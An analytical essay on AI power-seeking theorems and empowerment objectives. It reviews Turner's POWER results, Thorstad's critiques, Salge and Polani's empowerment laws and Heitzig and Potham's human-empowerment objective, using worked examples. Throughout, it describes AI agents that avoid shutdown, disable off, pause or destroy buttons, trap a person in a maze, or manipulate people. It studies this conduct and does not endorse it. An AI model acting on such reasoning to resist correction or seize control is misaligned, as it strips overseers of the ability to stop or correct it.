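The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI is likely to disempower humanity. Even if power would help with many goals, an agent may have other goals that stop it from seeking power. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would pursue power so far that people permanently lost theirs, but the theorems support only a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

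The definition of POWER adds to the difficulty because it is broad enough that even an agent that wants to save the whales may seek it. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues themselves write that they don't yet understand when POWER-seeking would disempower others.

An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), bears more directly on people and doesn't rely on counting reward functions. As Thorstad describes it, their agent divides resources among regions of the universe and adds up the value it places on each region. It will take resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever they bring a gain elsewhere. If it cares about the region's state by at most an amount c, it will still take them when the gain exceeds c. The risk to people therefore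 depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region they live in. Thorstad points out that its designers could make this weight large, and the agent would then move resources to people.

Another objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines an agent that values being shut down above everything else. Most permutations of its values would favour staying on, but that could matter only if the agent might easily have ended up with permuted values. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. There are many ways to harm her, so most permutations of his values favour a crime. This doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values didn't come from a random shuffle.

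Thorstad's "Dreamland" shows how much the count depends on the way we describe the world. Suppose we add a third path to the fork, leading to 96 connected rooms that the agent can never leave. With the four original end states, that makes 100 places to stay, so 96% of permutations favour Dreamland. Thorstad proposes filling it with harmless activities such as counting sheep. If most AIs would go there, we could make them safe by offering it. But if they would notice that the rooms are all much the same, we can no longer argue from the number of states.

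A defender could group similar states before counting, but the result depends on how we group them. If we treat Dreamland as one outcome, the right side again has the most, with three outcomes out of five. But an AI might also see the three end states on the right as versions of the same disaster, and then each path has one outcome out of three. To choose between these groupings, we would need to know what the AI cares about, and the count was meant to work without that knowledge.

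### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems describe agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents are rarely optimal and real tasks are rarely fully observable, and they stress that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner added a more basic caveat in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, arguing that training by reward strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and that this needn't produce an agent that wants reward. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function may therefore reveal little about the agent developers get by training on that function.

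*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents act optimally. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it to a different outcome. If every setting that sends an agent left has enough counterparts that send it right, the argument from swapping still works for agents that choose imperfectly, including Boltzmann-rational ones. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this extends to advanced trained agents, because different settings of the reward "would train different internal goals into the agent". As Thorstad objects, this goes well beyond what they prove. The share of settings that lead to power-seeking also doesn't determine how often developers will choose such settings.

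*Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, takes some account of training. They assume that the agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of the objection about the old lady, because training can constrain an agent's values in familiar situations and still leave them open in unfamiliar ones. But the result depends on an assumption about how likely each remaining goal is. Real training probably favours some ways of extending a goal to new situations over others, and nobody knows whether the favoured ones are safe.

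Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. He reports that it refused and gave sensible moral reasons, and he offers this as evidence that AI systems understand moral limits. But a reply in conversation is weak evidence about how an agent will behave during a long task. By 2026, developers had reported agents that got around restrictions or gained access nobody had given them while working on a task. These incidents show that AI agents can seek power as a means to an end, but not how many possible goals would lead them to do it.

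### Are people's goals any more uniform?

The objection that a count of goals is not a probability also applies to people. A uniform prior treats every state as equally likely to be what someone wants. Suppose a person wants exactly one of the four end states in the fork, and an assistant has to choose a passage for her. If all four are equally likely, sending her right gets her what she wants 75% of the time. If the left end state is her home, and there is a 60% chance that she wants to go home, sending her right succeeds only 40% of the time.

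Cannell openly relies on a uniform prior. He argues that uncertainty about people's future values grows until it becomes a maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least, and that raising empowerment serves values distributed this way. But a uniform distribution depends on which states are listed as possible goals. If the list includes the 96 rooms of Dreamland, they inflate a person's POWER just as useless switches did. Anyone who rejects the power-seeking theorems because of Dreamland should also reject a case for human empowerment that counts every distinguishable state as a possible goal.

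An assistant can sometimes help without a prior over the person's goals. If it opens the right passage and leaves the left one open, a person who chooses well can't end up worse off, whatever she wants. The likelihood of different goals matters only when an option has a downside or replaces another. An AI can benefit in the same way from options that have no downside. If it could still switch itself off later, staying on for now would do little to set back almost any goal it might have. This is a reason to expect some reluctance to shut down, even without counting permutations, but not to expect an AI to sacrifice much to stay on.

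Where options do have drawbacks, an assistant can improve on a uniform prior over the person's goals. It can use what is known about what people tend to want, ask the person, and correct itself when she objects. But this gives up some of what made empowerment attractive, which was that the assistant didn't need to know her goals. To predict what an AI will do, we would similarly need to know which goals training produces, and that is much harder to learn.

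The swap does mean that anyone who prefers the left must justify it with knowledge about the particular states, since every distribution of goals that favours the left has a shuffled counterpart that favours the right. Turner and colleagues grant that AI designers have some of this knowledge, since they usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

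## What happens if an AI is given a drive for its own empowerment?

In the power-seeking theorems, an AI gains power only as a means to some other goal. A designer can also make power the goal by rewarding an AI for its own empowerment. The formula is the same one an assistant would use to help a person, but with the AI's actions in place of the person's.

### Four rooms and an off state

Suppose an AI must either switch off for good or enter a group of four rooms. It can move freely between the rooms or stay in one, but it can't return to the start. If the off state and the four rooms all have different rewards, an AI that maximizes its average reward will switch off only when the off state has the highest one. This is true for one in five of the ways to assign those rewards to the five states, a small example of Corollary 6.14.

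If the AI's only goal is its own empowerment, measured one step ahead, switching off is never its best option. It can reach four states from each room, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment, but only one state once it is off, which gives it 0 bits. With an ordinary reward function, developers could at least choose one of the permutations that favour shutdown. An empowerment goal leaves them nothing to permute, so the tendency across goals to avoid shutdown becomes a fixed preference.

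In practice, designers would more often add empowerment to the reward for some task. Suppose the five rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each bit of empowerment earns the AI a bonus of c at every step. Each room then earns an extra 2c, and the probability that switching off is best is

(1 − 2c)⁵ / 5, for c up to 1/2

This is 20% without the bonus, 12% at c = 0.05 and 0.6% at c = 0.25. It is zero at c = 0.5 and above.

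The drive also gives the AI a reason to disable an off switch that someone else holds. Suppose the AI is in one of the rooms, and at each step there is a 10% chance that a person turns it off. Its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.8, because a tenth of its choices have no effect, and disabling the switch would restore the missing 0.2 bits. A switch that only the AI could press would instead raise its empowerment to 2.32 bits, because being off would be a fifth state it could reach. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe the same pattern with a cliff. An agent that maximises empowerment may prefer to stand where it *could* jump off, though it never would, but it keeps further back if it might fall by accident.

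All this is certain only for an AI that calculates its empowerment and acts on the result. If developers instead use empowerment as a reward in training, Turner's caveat about reward applies, and the trained agent may pursue something else.

### Why designers want such a drive

Hand-written rewards are of little use to a robot in situations that nobody foresaw. Salge and Polani want a general guideline for these situations. It should give the robot something sensible to do when it has no task, and help it choose between several ways of doing the same job. It should also keep people safe without relying on a kill switch, because a robot that suddenly stops can do harm too. A drive for empowerment fits these aims, and designers don't have to rewrite it for every new body, because the robot only needs a model of how its actions affect its own sensors.

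The drive produces good behaviour in simple machines. In 2011 Tobias Jung, Daniel Polani and Peter Stone used it to balance a pendulum and stabilise a bicycle, with no reward for staying upright. The drive favours staying upright because an upright bicycle can go to far more places than a fallen one. It also favours self-preservation without an extra rule, because a broken robot has zero empowerment.

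A drive for its own empowerment can interfere with an AI's task. A 2013 robot had the task of following a person, but its designers also had it maintain its own empowerment. It kept clear of walls and obstacles, as they had hoped, but it also avoided the narrow passage that separated it from the person, because it would have had little room to move there.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that researchers also use such drives for exploration and for learning skills. The drive gives an agent that rarely sees a reward another reason to try things, and the agent can use the skills it has practised when it is later given a task. The same paper warns that these drives may lead to antisocial behaviour when people are around.

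Empowerment is an odd choice for exploration, though. A room with four exits offers 2 bits of empowerment only if the agent can predict where each exit leads. Until it learns this, its estimate is lower, and if the exits seem random the estimate is zero. Salge and Polani therefore expect that an agent driven by empowerment might at first avoid complicated new situations, including other agents, whereas a curious agent would seek them out.

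### Would a general learner acquire the drive anyway?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) claims, roughly, that every sufficiently general agent ends up maximising its own empowerment. If so, it would hardly matter whether designers asked for it. The paper starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in, weights each by its plausibility, and plans for the most reward. No real computer could run it. A later variant, Self-AIXI, replaces exhaustive planning with learning, by predicting its own behaviour and improving on it.

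Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that can't exceed the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi write it as

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap

where the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's predictions of its own behaviour, added up over the steps. As the agent learns, its behaviour approaches the optimal policy and the gap shrinks to zero. They conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

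The conclusion doesn't follow, because a shrinking gap makes the estimate more accurate without increasing the agent's empowerment. Suppose an agent can enter either a dead end with a reward of 1 or a group of four rooms with no reward. At first it expects to go either way, so the gap is 1 bit. Once it has learned the rewards, it always enters the dead end, and both the gap and its empowerment are zero.

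Another problem with the derivation is that it uses the same symbol for the policy that earns the most reward and the one that would carry the most information. These usually differ, since an agent that always takes the best action produces no information. Hayashi and Takahashi also add the gap to Self-AIXI themselves, with a weight λ, and state that λ = 0 gives the original agent, although their abstract describes the gap as an established term of Self-AIXI. They report no experiments.

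Their warning does apply to agents whose designers have built in an empowerment bonus. If two regions offer the same reward, an agent that seeks only reward may be indifferent between them, while an agent with the bonus will go where it has more control. Hayashi and Takahashi point out that this holds even for a seemingly harmless design, such as an AI scientist motivated by curiosity. They suggest that designers could reduce the bonus over time until the ordinary reward dominates. That might come too late if the agent has already gained control of something and its ordinary goal gives it no reason to give it up.

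### Replacing the three laws of robotics

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must not injure a person or let one come to harm. They must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and protect themselves unless this breaks either of the others. Salge and Polani think the laws capture what people want from any tool, but they doubt that a robot could apply words like "harm" reliably, since even lawyers argue about them. They propose replacing each law with a channel capacity:

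| Asimov's law | Replacement | Whose actions | Whose sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't harm people or let them come to harm | Human empowerment | The person's | The person's |
| Obey people | Transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's |
| Protect yourself | Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's |

The robot chooses its actions to raise all three. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but only if she is close enough to walk past. The robot would therefore block the laser exactly when this is useful to her.

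Transfer empowerment is meant to keep the robot within her reach. A robot that only protected its own empowerment and hers might wander off, because it doesn't affect her from far away. The robot can increase transfer empowerment by responding to her consistently, for example by moving in the same direction as she does. She could then learn to direct it with gestures. The measure doesn't depend on what the robot does in response, as Salge and Polani acknowledge. A robot that reliably did the opposite of every order would score as well as an obedient one. Its owner could learn to give the opposite orders, but the robot still wouldn't be obeying them.

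The conflict between the measures is clearest around the off switch. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a fixed distance. The robot's own empowerment is zero inside that distance and low just outside it, since she might step forward, so a robot that maximized only its own empowerment would stay well away from her. Transfer empowerment is highest at the boundary, because there she can stop the robot or leave it running by moving a little. A robot that maximized only transfer empowerment would therefore stay where she could easily stop it.

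Asimov's laws resolve conflicts by strict ranking. Salge and Polani reject such a ranking for their three measures because the robot can nearly always find some tiny further gain in human empowerment, so it would never act on the other two measures. They also imagine a robot that must either scratch one person slightly or let every robot on earth be destroyed. Under a strict ranking, it would let the robots be destroyed to spare the person the scratch.

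The alternative is a weighted sum, though they admit there is no obvious choice of weights. Suppose switching off a robot would raise its owner's empowerment by 1 bit and lower the robot's by 2 bits. With equal weights, the robot should stay on. It should be switched off only if the owner's empowerment has more than twice the weight of the robot's.

Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone might be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead. The robot would keep itself in working order because a working robot is useful to people, and the other two measures would just be short-term substitutes for this calculation. If so, a robot using the full calculation would have no reason of its own to stay on once people were better off without it, but a robot using the substitutes would still have one, because its formula counts its own empowerment. Nobody can yet do the calculation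 over long horizons, so designers would be tempted to use the substitutes.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Turner and colleagues did not settle when an AI that gains power takes it from others. Salge and Polani suggest that control over any particular thing is a limited resource, because if one agent fully controls it, the other has no control. That is true of the control people exercise, but the total potential control over a thing can change with how each agent behaves. Suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. If a person and a robot both leave their switches alone, each could decide whether the lamp is on, so each has 1 bit of potential control, for a total of 2. If the robot starts flipping its switch at random, it still has 1 bit but the person has none, so the total falls to 1. If both flip at random, neither has any.

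POWER behaves similarly in games. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner define a player's POWER as the best reward she could expect if the others kept playing as they do, averaged over the goals she might have. They prove that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWERs add up to at least that total. The two are equal exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only her own strategy.

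A coin game illustrates this. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match, while the second wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins every time and has a POWER of 1. The second could win every time by showing tails, so her POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 1/2, and the total is 1. In any constant-sum game, a player's POWER is at least the reward she actually gets, and exceeds it only if she is missing an opportunity. The rewards add up to the constant, so any excess in total POWER comes from missed opportunities.

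Stavrianos and Turner think this suggests a general principle of scarcity, in which agents leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit as they become more capable, so one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. One commenter found the result obvious. Turner replied that he had at first expected the players' total POWER to always be constant and was surprised to be wrong.

The theorem is less informative about AI than the principle suggests, because a constant-sum game assumes total conflict from the start. A player's POWER also depends only on how the others play, so she cannot raise it by acting differently, and the game has no power-seeking actions of the kind in the earlier theorems. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend the definition to games with several steps, where a player could improve her position first and use it later.

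When goals coincide, POWER needn't be scarce. If both players win a point whenever their coins match, and both always show heads, each has a POWER of 1 and neither loses when the other wins. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats total conflict and identical goals as the two extremes of a more general relationship. Players with identical goals still need to coordinate to have high POWER. If both choose at random in the coin game, each has a POWER of only 1/2, and this too is an equilibrium.

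### A human and an AI in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo simulate cases between these extremes. A "human" and an "AI" move around a maze of 31 cells. The human first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moves at random. Her policies then stay fixed, and the AI learns the best response to each one for reward functions of its own. Harris and Suo mean this to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed by comparison. Finally, they compute both agents' POWER for every combination of positions, using the policies the human learned earlier to calculate hers.

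The two agents' rewards were statistically unrelated. Even so, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The table shows the correlation between their POWERs across all positions:

| | Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Both can occupy the same cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| They can't occupy the same cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Preventing the agents from sharing a cell made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost POWER by standing next to each other and so both gained by keeping apart. It made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to shut her in. This advantage appeared quite suddenly, somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised Harris and Suo.

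An AI whose goal is its own POWER would always seek these positions, whereas an AI with an ordinary goal would shut her in only if doing so served that goal.

In their summary of the series, Harris and Suo call the results direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, since agents whose final goals don't compete still compete over the means. The results depend heavily on what the goals are about. Each agent's rewards are attached to *combinations* of the two agents' positions, 961 of them when the two can share a cell, so the human cares where the AI is, and her preference about that changes with her own position. In the first row of the table, the agents can walk through each other, so if each cared only about its own position, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be zero. The conflict in that row comes entirely from goals that concern the other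 agent.

People do care what an AI does, so such goals aren't absurd. But we can learn little about real conflicts from the size of the correlation unless people's concerns resemble independent random numbers, which they don't. The fixed policies also make the human look more helpless than she would be, because she keeps acting as if the AI were still moving at random.

The second row is better evidence because one agent can physically obstruct the other. A maze in which each agent cared only about its own position would be a cleaner test, because it would show how much of the AI's gain from trapping someone remains under that condition.

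Harris and Suo also varied how often the two agents had identical goals, using a nine-cell grid where the agents could overlap. The correlation between their POWERs rose from about −0.5 with unrelated goals to 1 with identical ones, crossing zero when the goals were identical in about one case out of five. With fully shared goals, the human benefited when the AI had more room to move, so an AI's gain in power isn't always a loss to people.

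### The wrong owner or the wrong sign

If a programmer using the method of Myers and colleagues mistakenly feeds in the assistant's action instead of the person's, the program still runs but rewards the assistant for its own influence rather than the person's. Myers and colleagues don't discuss this mistake, but they warn that practitioners must consider whose empowerment to maximise, since it is easy to single out one person. Reversing the sign is also trivial and would make the "assistant" minimise someone's empowerment. Myers and colleagues suggest that people could use such a tool against political opponents.

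In 2016 Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton built a dungeon-game companion that combines several kinds of empowerment. According to Salge and Polani, the part that raises the player's empowerment makes the companion step out of the player's way and kill enemies about to shoot her. In 2018 Guckelsberger, Salge and Julian Togelius made a character minimise the player's empowerment instead, and it became an adversary.

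The companion's concern for its own empowerment caused trouble even with the right sign. When two enemies threatened both the companion and the player, it saved itself first and let her take some damage. Salge and Polani defend this, since keeping a companion may be worth losing a little health. In another version, the player had arrows that could kill the companion, and it kept out of her line of fire because it assumed she was equally likely to take any action, including shooting it. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by having it assume she would never kill it.

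The same assumption would remove an AI's reason to disable its off switch. If the AI is sure that nobody will press the switch, its empowerment is 2 bits whether the switch works or not. But the assumption is false whenever people might want to turn the AI off, and an AI that learned to predict them more accurately would regain its incentive to disable the switch.

The direction of transfer empowerment matters too. When driven only by its own empowerment, the companion wouldn't follow the player into narrow corridors. The designers solved this by rewarding it for influence over what the player perceived, which kept it close to her, but it could also exert that influence by blocking or shooting her. Salge and Polani prefer to reward the person's influence over the robot, partly so that the robot has no incentive to take control away from her. A robot rewarded for its influence over the person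 might also gain by making her reactions more predictable, which in a capable AI could amount to manipulation.

A recipient error can occur without a programming mistake. To calculate human empowerment, a robot has to recognise the person and know which actions are hers. Suppose a copilot can override a pilot's commands and records only the commands the craft carried out. If it treats all of these as the pilot's, it could mistake overriding her more often for giving her more influence. Even with correct records, an assistant can serve one person at another's expense, as Yang and colleagues found with their bystander.

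If a sign error made the assistant minimize human empowerment, testers would probably notice quickly, because it would start taking away the person's options. An AI that empowers itself is harder to detect because, as Cannell conceded, one that works for people would also gather power at first. The two differ most clearly when a loss for the AI would benefit the person. One test is to let a simulated person benefit from switching the assistant off, and see whether the assistant interferes with the switch.

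## Would an AI that serves human empowerment still seek power?

Power is useful to an AI even if its only aim is to widen people's options. More money, computing power or access could help it do this, and being shut down would stop it. We can't infer the strength of this incentive from the power-seeking theorems, because they concern majorities of reward functions and human empowerment is one particular objective, so we have to work out which actions would best serve that objective.

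The goal of human empowerment also gives an AI a reason not to take control away from people. A person who can direct or stop an AI can bring about more than a person who can't, so taking that control away would tend to reduce human empowerment.

### An off switch

Suppose a person can use a running AI to reach any of 8 outcomes. If she switches it off, she can reach 2 others, such as doing the job by hand or leaving it undone. That makes 10 outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Disabling the switch would leave her with 8 outcomes and 3 bits, so an AI that maximises her empowerment would not disable it.

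Now suppose the AI could finish longer projects if nobody could interrupt it, and these would open up 4 more outcomes. Disabling the switch would then give her 12 outcomes, or 3.58 bits. With the same objective, the AI now disables the switch, because doing so increases her empowerment as the AI measures it.

In general, the AI removes the switch whenever running without interruption adds more outcomes than being switched off does. This depends on how the designers list the outcomes, not on how important the outcomes are. For example, the AI would keep the switch if the list counted ten ways of doing the job by hand as separate outcomes.

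The person's ability to give orders is safer than her ability to stop the AI. She reaches the 8 outcomes by telling the AI which one she wants. If it ignored her and always produced the same one, she could reach only 3 outcomes, including the 2 she gets by switching it off. Her empowerment would fall by 1.74 bits, compared with only 0.32 bits for losing the switch in the first version.

An AI that maximizes effective empowerment has even less reason to preserve the switch. If she uses it 1% of the time and otherwise chooses equally among the 8 outcomes, the switch adds about 0.05 bits. One more outcome, chosen as often as the other 8, would add 0.17 bits, so the AI would give up the switch to add one.

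People want an off switch mainly in case something is wrong with the AI, which is also when its counts are least reliable. An AI that overestimates its usefulness might expect to provide 12 outcomes when it will provide only 6, and would remove the switch because of that mistake.

### Measuring power by goals

A more elaborate objective might do better. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed one for an AI that affects many people at once. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, from August 2026, derives a revised version from axioms. It builds up the objective in stages, the first two of which make up the familiar measure of individual power:

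| Stage | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one goal | C = 1 if attained, otherwise γₕ × expected C one step later | γₕ, her discount rate |
| One person, all goals | I = log₂ Σ C^ζ | ζ > 1, preference for reliable options |
| Everyone, now | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) | ξ > 0, aversion to inequality |
| Everyone, over time | L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ | γᵣ, the AI's discount rate; η > 0, aversion to uneven power over time; ρ > 0, aversion to uncertainty |
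| The AI's choice | probability of an action proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term power to expect after it | βᵣ, how strictly the AI maximises |

If a person is certain to attain a goal in two steps and γₕ is 0.9, her capability C is 0.81. If the world reaches a final state where the goal is unmet, C is 0. The AI calculates C from its own policy, a model of how she would act if she had that goal, and the average behaviour of everyone else.

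The axioms require C to depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, to be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and to increase whenever prospects one step later improve. Many formulas satisfy these and the remaining axioms. The paper uses the simplest one and describes this as a pragmatic choice.

The axioms for individual power are stricter. Under one of them, a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect how they compare, so the measure must be a function of a sum over goals. Under another, delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives a person more power, so each term must be a power of C. The preference for reliable options makes the exponent ζ greater than 1. Finally, power in two unrelated situations should add up, which only a logarithm achieves. Someone with 8 options in one and 4 in the other has 32 combinations,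 or 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

The paper's main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. If a person reaches one of k goals at random, whatever she does, she has (1 − ζ) × log₂ k bits. At ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, the negative of what she would have if she could attain any of the goals for certain. This symmetry doesn't show that people value reliability to that degree.

Proposition 3 is the earlier result that, with outcomes as goals and ζ = 1, a fully rational person's I in a single choice is at least as large as her empowerment. The proof uses the highest probability with which any action produces each outcome. If Z is the sum of these probabilities, then I = log₂ Z, and dividing them by Z gives a distribution q over outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as q does, so each action's distribution of outcomes diverges from q by at most log₂ Z. Mutual information is the average divergence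 of these distributions from the overall distribution of outcomes, which can't exceed their average divergence from q.

For larger ζ, the proposition bounds a stricter version of empowerment, which subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. With the two buttons that open the wrong door one time in ten, this version is 0.06 bits at ζ = 2, and I is 0.70. The result relates the two measures, but it relies on treating every outcome as a goal, so useless switches still raise both.

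In the off-switch example, every outcome is certain. If each outcome counts as a goal and we ignore delays, *I* equals the empowerment figures of 3.32, 3 and 3.58 bits. Any greater willingness to accept correction must come from the later stages.

### Adding up people and moments

The aggregate P gives more weight to people with less power. Suppose an AI divides 10 units of money between two people, and each unit gives its owner one bit of power. Their power sums to 10 bits however the AI divides the money. At ξ = 1, P is 4 bits for an equal split and about 0 if one person gets everything. The AI therefore prefers to divide resources equally, unless concentrating them increases power enough to outweigh its aversion to inequality.

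Heitzig and Potham mainly worry that AI will disempower people, so they don't want large gains for the powerful to justify it. At ξ = 1, no gain for one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options, if both started with 1 bit. They connect this to minimal individual rights. Losses are easier to offset when people have more options. They calculate that if someone loses one of many options, the AI can compensate by giving two to another person with equally many, or five to a person with twice as many.

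The protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows. According to a corollary in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, it holds against gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 other people, which is one person at ξ = 1. If two others rise from 1 bit to more than 2 bits at that setting, P goes up even though the first person has lost her last choice. Protecting her against gains for 8 billion others would require a ξ of about 33, and P would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people.

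One axiom requires that adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, which means that adding anyone with less power lowers it. At ξ = 1, one person with 3 bits gives P = 3, and two such people give P = 2. The model assumes a fixed set of people, but an AI that could influence who belonged to that set would have a reason to prevent births or to stop counting someone. The paper predicts difficulties with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human, but doesn't work them out.

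Time raises the same problem. For one person and ξ = η = ρ = 1, the AI tries to keep the expected discounted sum of 1/N over time low, where N is the effective number of goals the person can attain (the sum inside the logarithm of I). Every moment adds to this sum, so fewer moments make it smaller. Suppose she can attain 8 goals at each step until the world reaches a final state, where only 1 remains. With hardly any discounting, the total is about 1.1 if this happens after one step and about 2.3 if it happens after ten, so the AI has reason to bring the end forward. Designers can avoid this by treating the end as a state that continues forever with little power, as the paper does when it models the destruction of the AI.

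### What the AI would do

The 2026 paper derives several behaviours for simple situations, including that the AI follows orders. It does so because it gains from committing in advance to how it will react, for example by labelling its buttons, since people can plan better when they know what each button does. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person and an AI that always takes the best action (βᵣ = ∞). In the 2025 version, people expect the worst from the AI unless it has ruled that out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates and not for its realism, so the incentive to commit is partly built in.

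The AI also asks for confirmation before it obeys. In one example, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and has a γₕ of 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, her capability for each of her two goals is 0.89. If it asks once, this rises to 0.96, because she can catch her own mistakes. Asking twice lowers it slightly, since each question causes delay and gives her another chance to answer wrongly. The 2025 paper, however, reports that two requests are best for the same numbers. If she made mistakes only 1% of the time, it would be best to obey immediately.

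This calculation sets γᵣ to 0, so the AI ignores all later power. A more patient AI has another reason to delay irreversible actions, because the person can still choose between them while the AI waits. It should still obey eventually, because her capability for a goal would be zero if the AI never carried out the order.

The AI doesn't offer as many options as it can. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. At β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6. With 6 options, she gets the one she wants about 60% of the time, and adding more would lower that chance too much. An AI that maximised plain empowerment would keep adding options.

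*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also expects, without proof, that the AI would follow helpful social norms and hesitate to give people the means to harm themselves. But the paper predicts that the AI might also make people hold false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps. For example, it may be the only one able to understand some of the research findings it shares. The objective doesn't discourage the AI from gaining power, because it doesn't include the AI's own power. The paper calls it debatable whether such power-seeking is a problem when people gain power too.

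The 2025 paper reports one simulation, in which a robot and a simulated person move around a small grid and a locked door blocks the person from their goal. The robot doesn't know the goal and treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The parameters were ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and βᵣ = 5, with both discount rates at 0.99.

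The experiment shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour that takes several steps, as both Du and colleagues and Myers and colleagues had found with simpler measures. It doesn't test whether the robot accepts correction, because nobody could stop it and helping the person never conflicted with obeying them. It also involved only one person, so it doesn't test the aversion to inequality between people.

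### Pause and destroy buttons

An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, change it or switch it off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* presents corrigibility as emerging from the objective. Its most direct test is Proposition 10, in which the AI can enable or disable a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. The person has y bits of power with the AI's help and x bits without, and each enabled button adds one bit. The proposition states that the AI will usually disable the destroy button, and will enable the pause button unless it is too helpful or expects the person to use the buttons too often.

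In the paper's numerical example, y is 100, x is 90 and γᵣ is 0.99. The AI keeps the pause button if it expects the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven. This threshold is much too generous. The appendix gives a state with y bits a cost of y^(−ξη), while the paper's own objective implies 2^(−ξηy). With the correct cost and d = y − x, the AI prefers an enabled pause button to no buttons if

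γᵣ × (probability of being paused at a given step) < (2^(ξη) − 1) / (2^(ξηd) − 1)

For ξ = η = 1, the threshold in the example falls from one in eleven to about one in a thousand. The table gives the highest probabilities the AI would accept. The last column assumes the person never pauses the AI.

| Bits of power the AI adds (d) | Keeps the pause button if paused less than | Keeps the destroy button if pressed less than |
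|---|---|---|
| 1 | always keeps it | 1 step in 600 |
| 3 | 14% of the time | 1 step in 3,000 |
| 5 | 3% of the time | 1 step in 12,500 |
| 10 | 0.1% of the time | 1 step in 405,000 |

An AI's tolerance for correction therefore falls exponentially as it becomes more useful. The objective assigns each moment a penalty of 1/N, where N is the number of goals the person can attain. When an AI that adds 10 bits pauses, she can attain about a thousandth as many goals, so the penalty for a paused moment is about a thousand times the normal one. The penalty on moments of low power therefore counts against pausing, even though she chose the pause herself.

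The AI has a reason to disable the destroy button even if it adds nothing to the person's power, because after a press the person can no longer use either that button or the pause button. With d = 0, the AI disables the destroy button when it expects a press more often than about once in 200 steps. The same reasoning led the assistant to keep a person in the corridor to preserve her options.

The paper concedes that its AI may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. Since the AI would refuse only when doing so increases aggregate human power, the paper leaves open whether refusal is undesirable. But people most need to be able to pause or destroy the AI when its estimate of aggregate human power is wrong, so the estimate can't justify taking that ability away.

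### Reasons for the AI to doubt itself

Heitzig and Potham don't want the AI to maximise its objective fully. They think the measure will almost certainly miss important aspects of power, and that full maximisation could push those aspects into a very bad state. The AI's model of the world may also be mistaken, so some actions will only seem to empower people. A finite βᵣ limits how far the AI relies on its own estimates and lets it explore.

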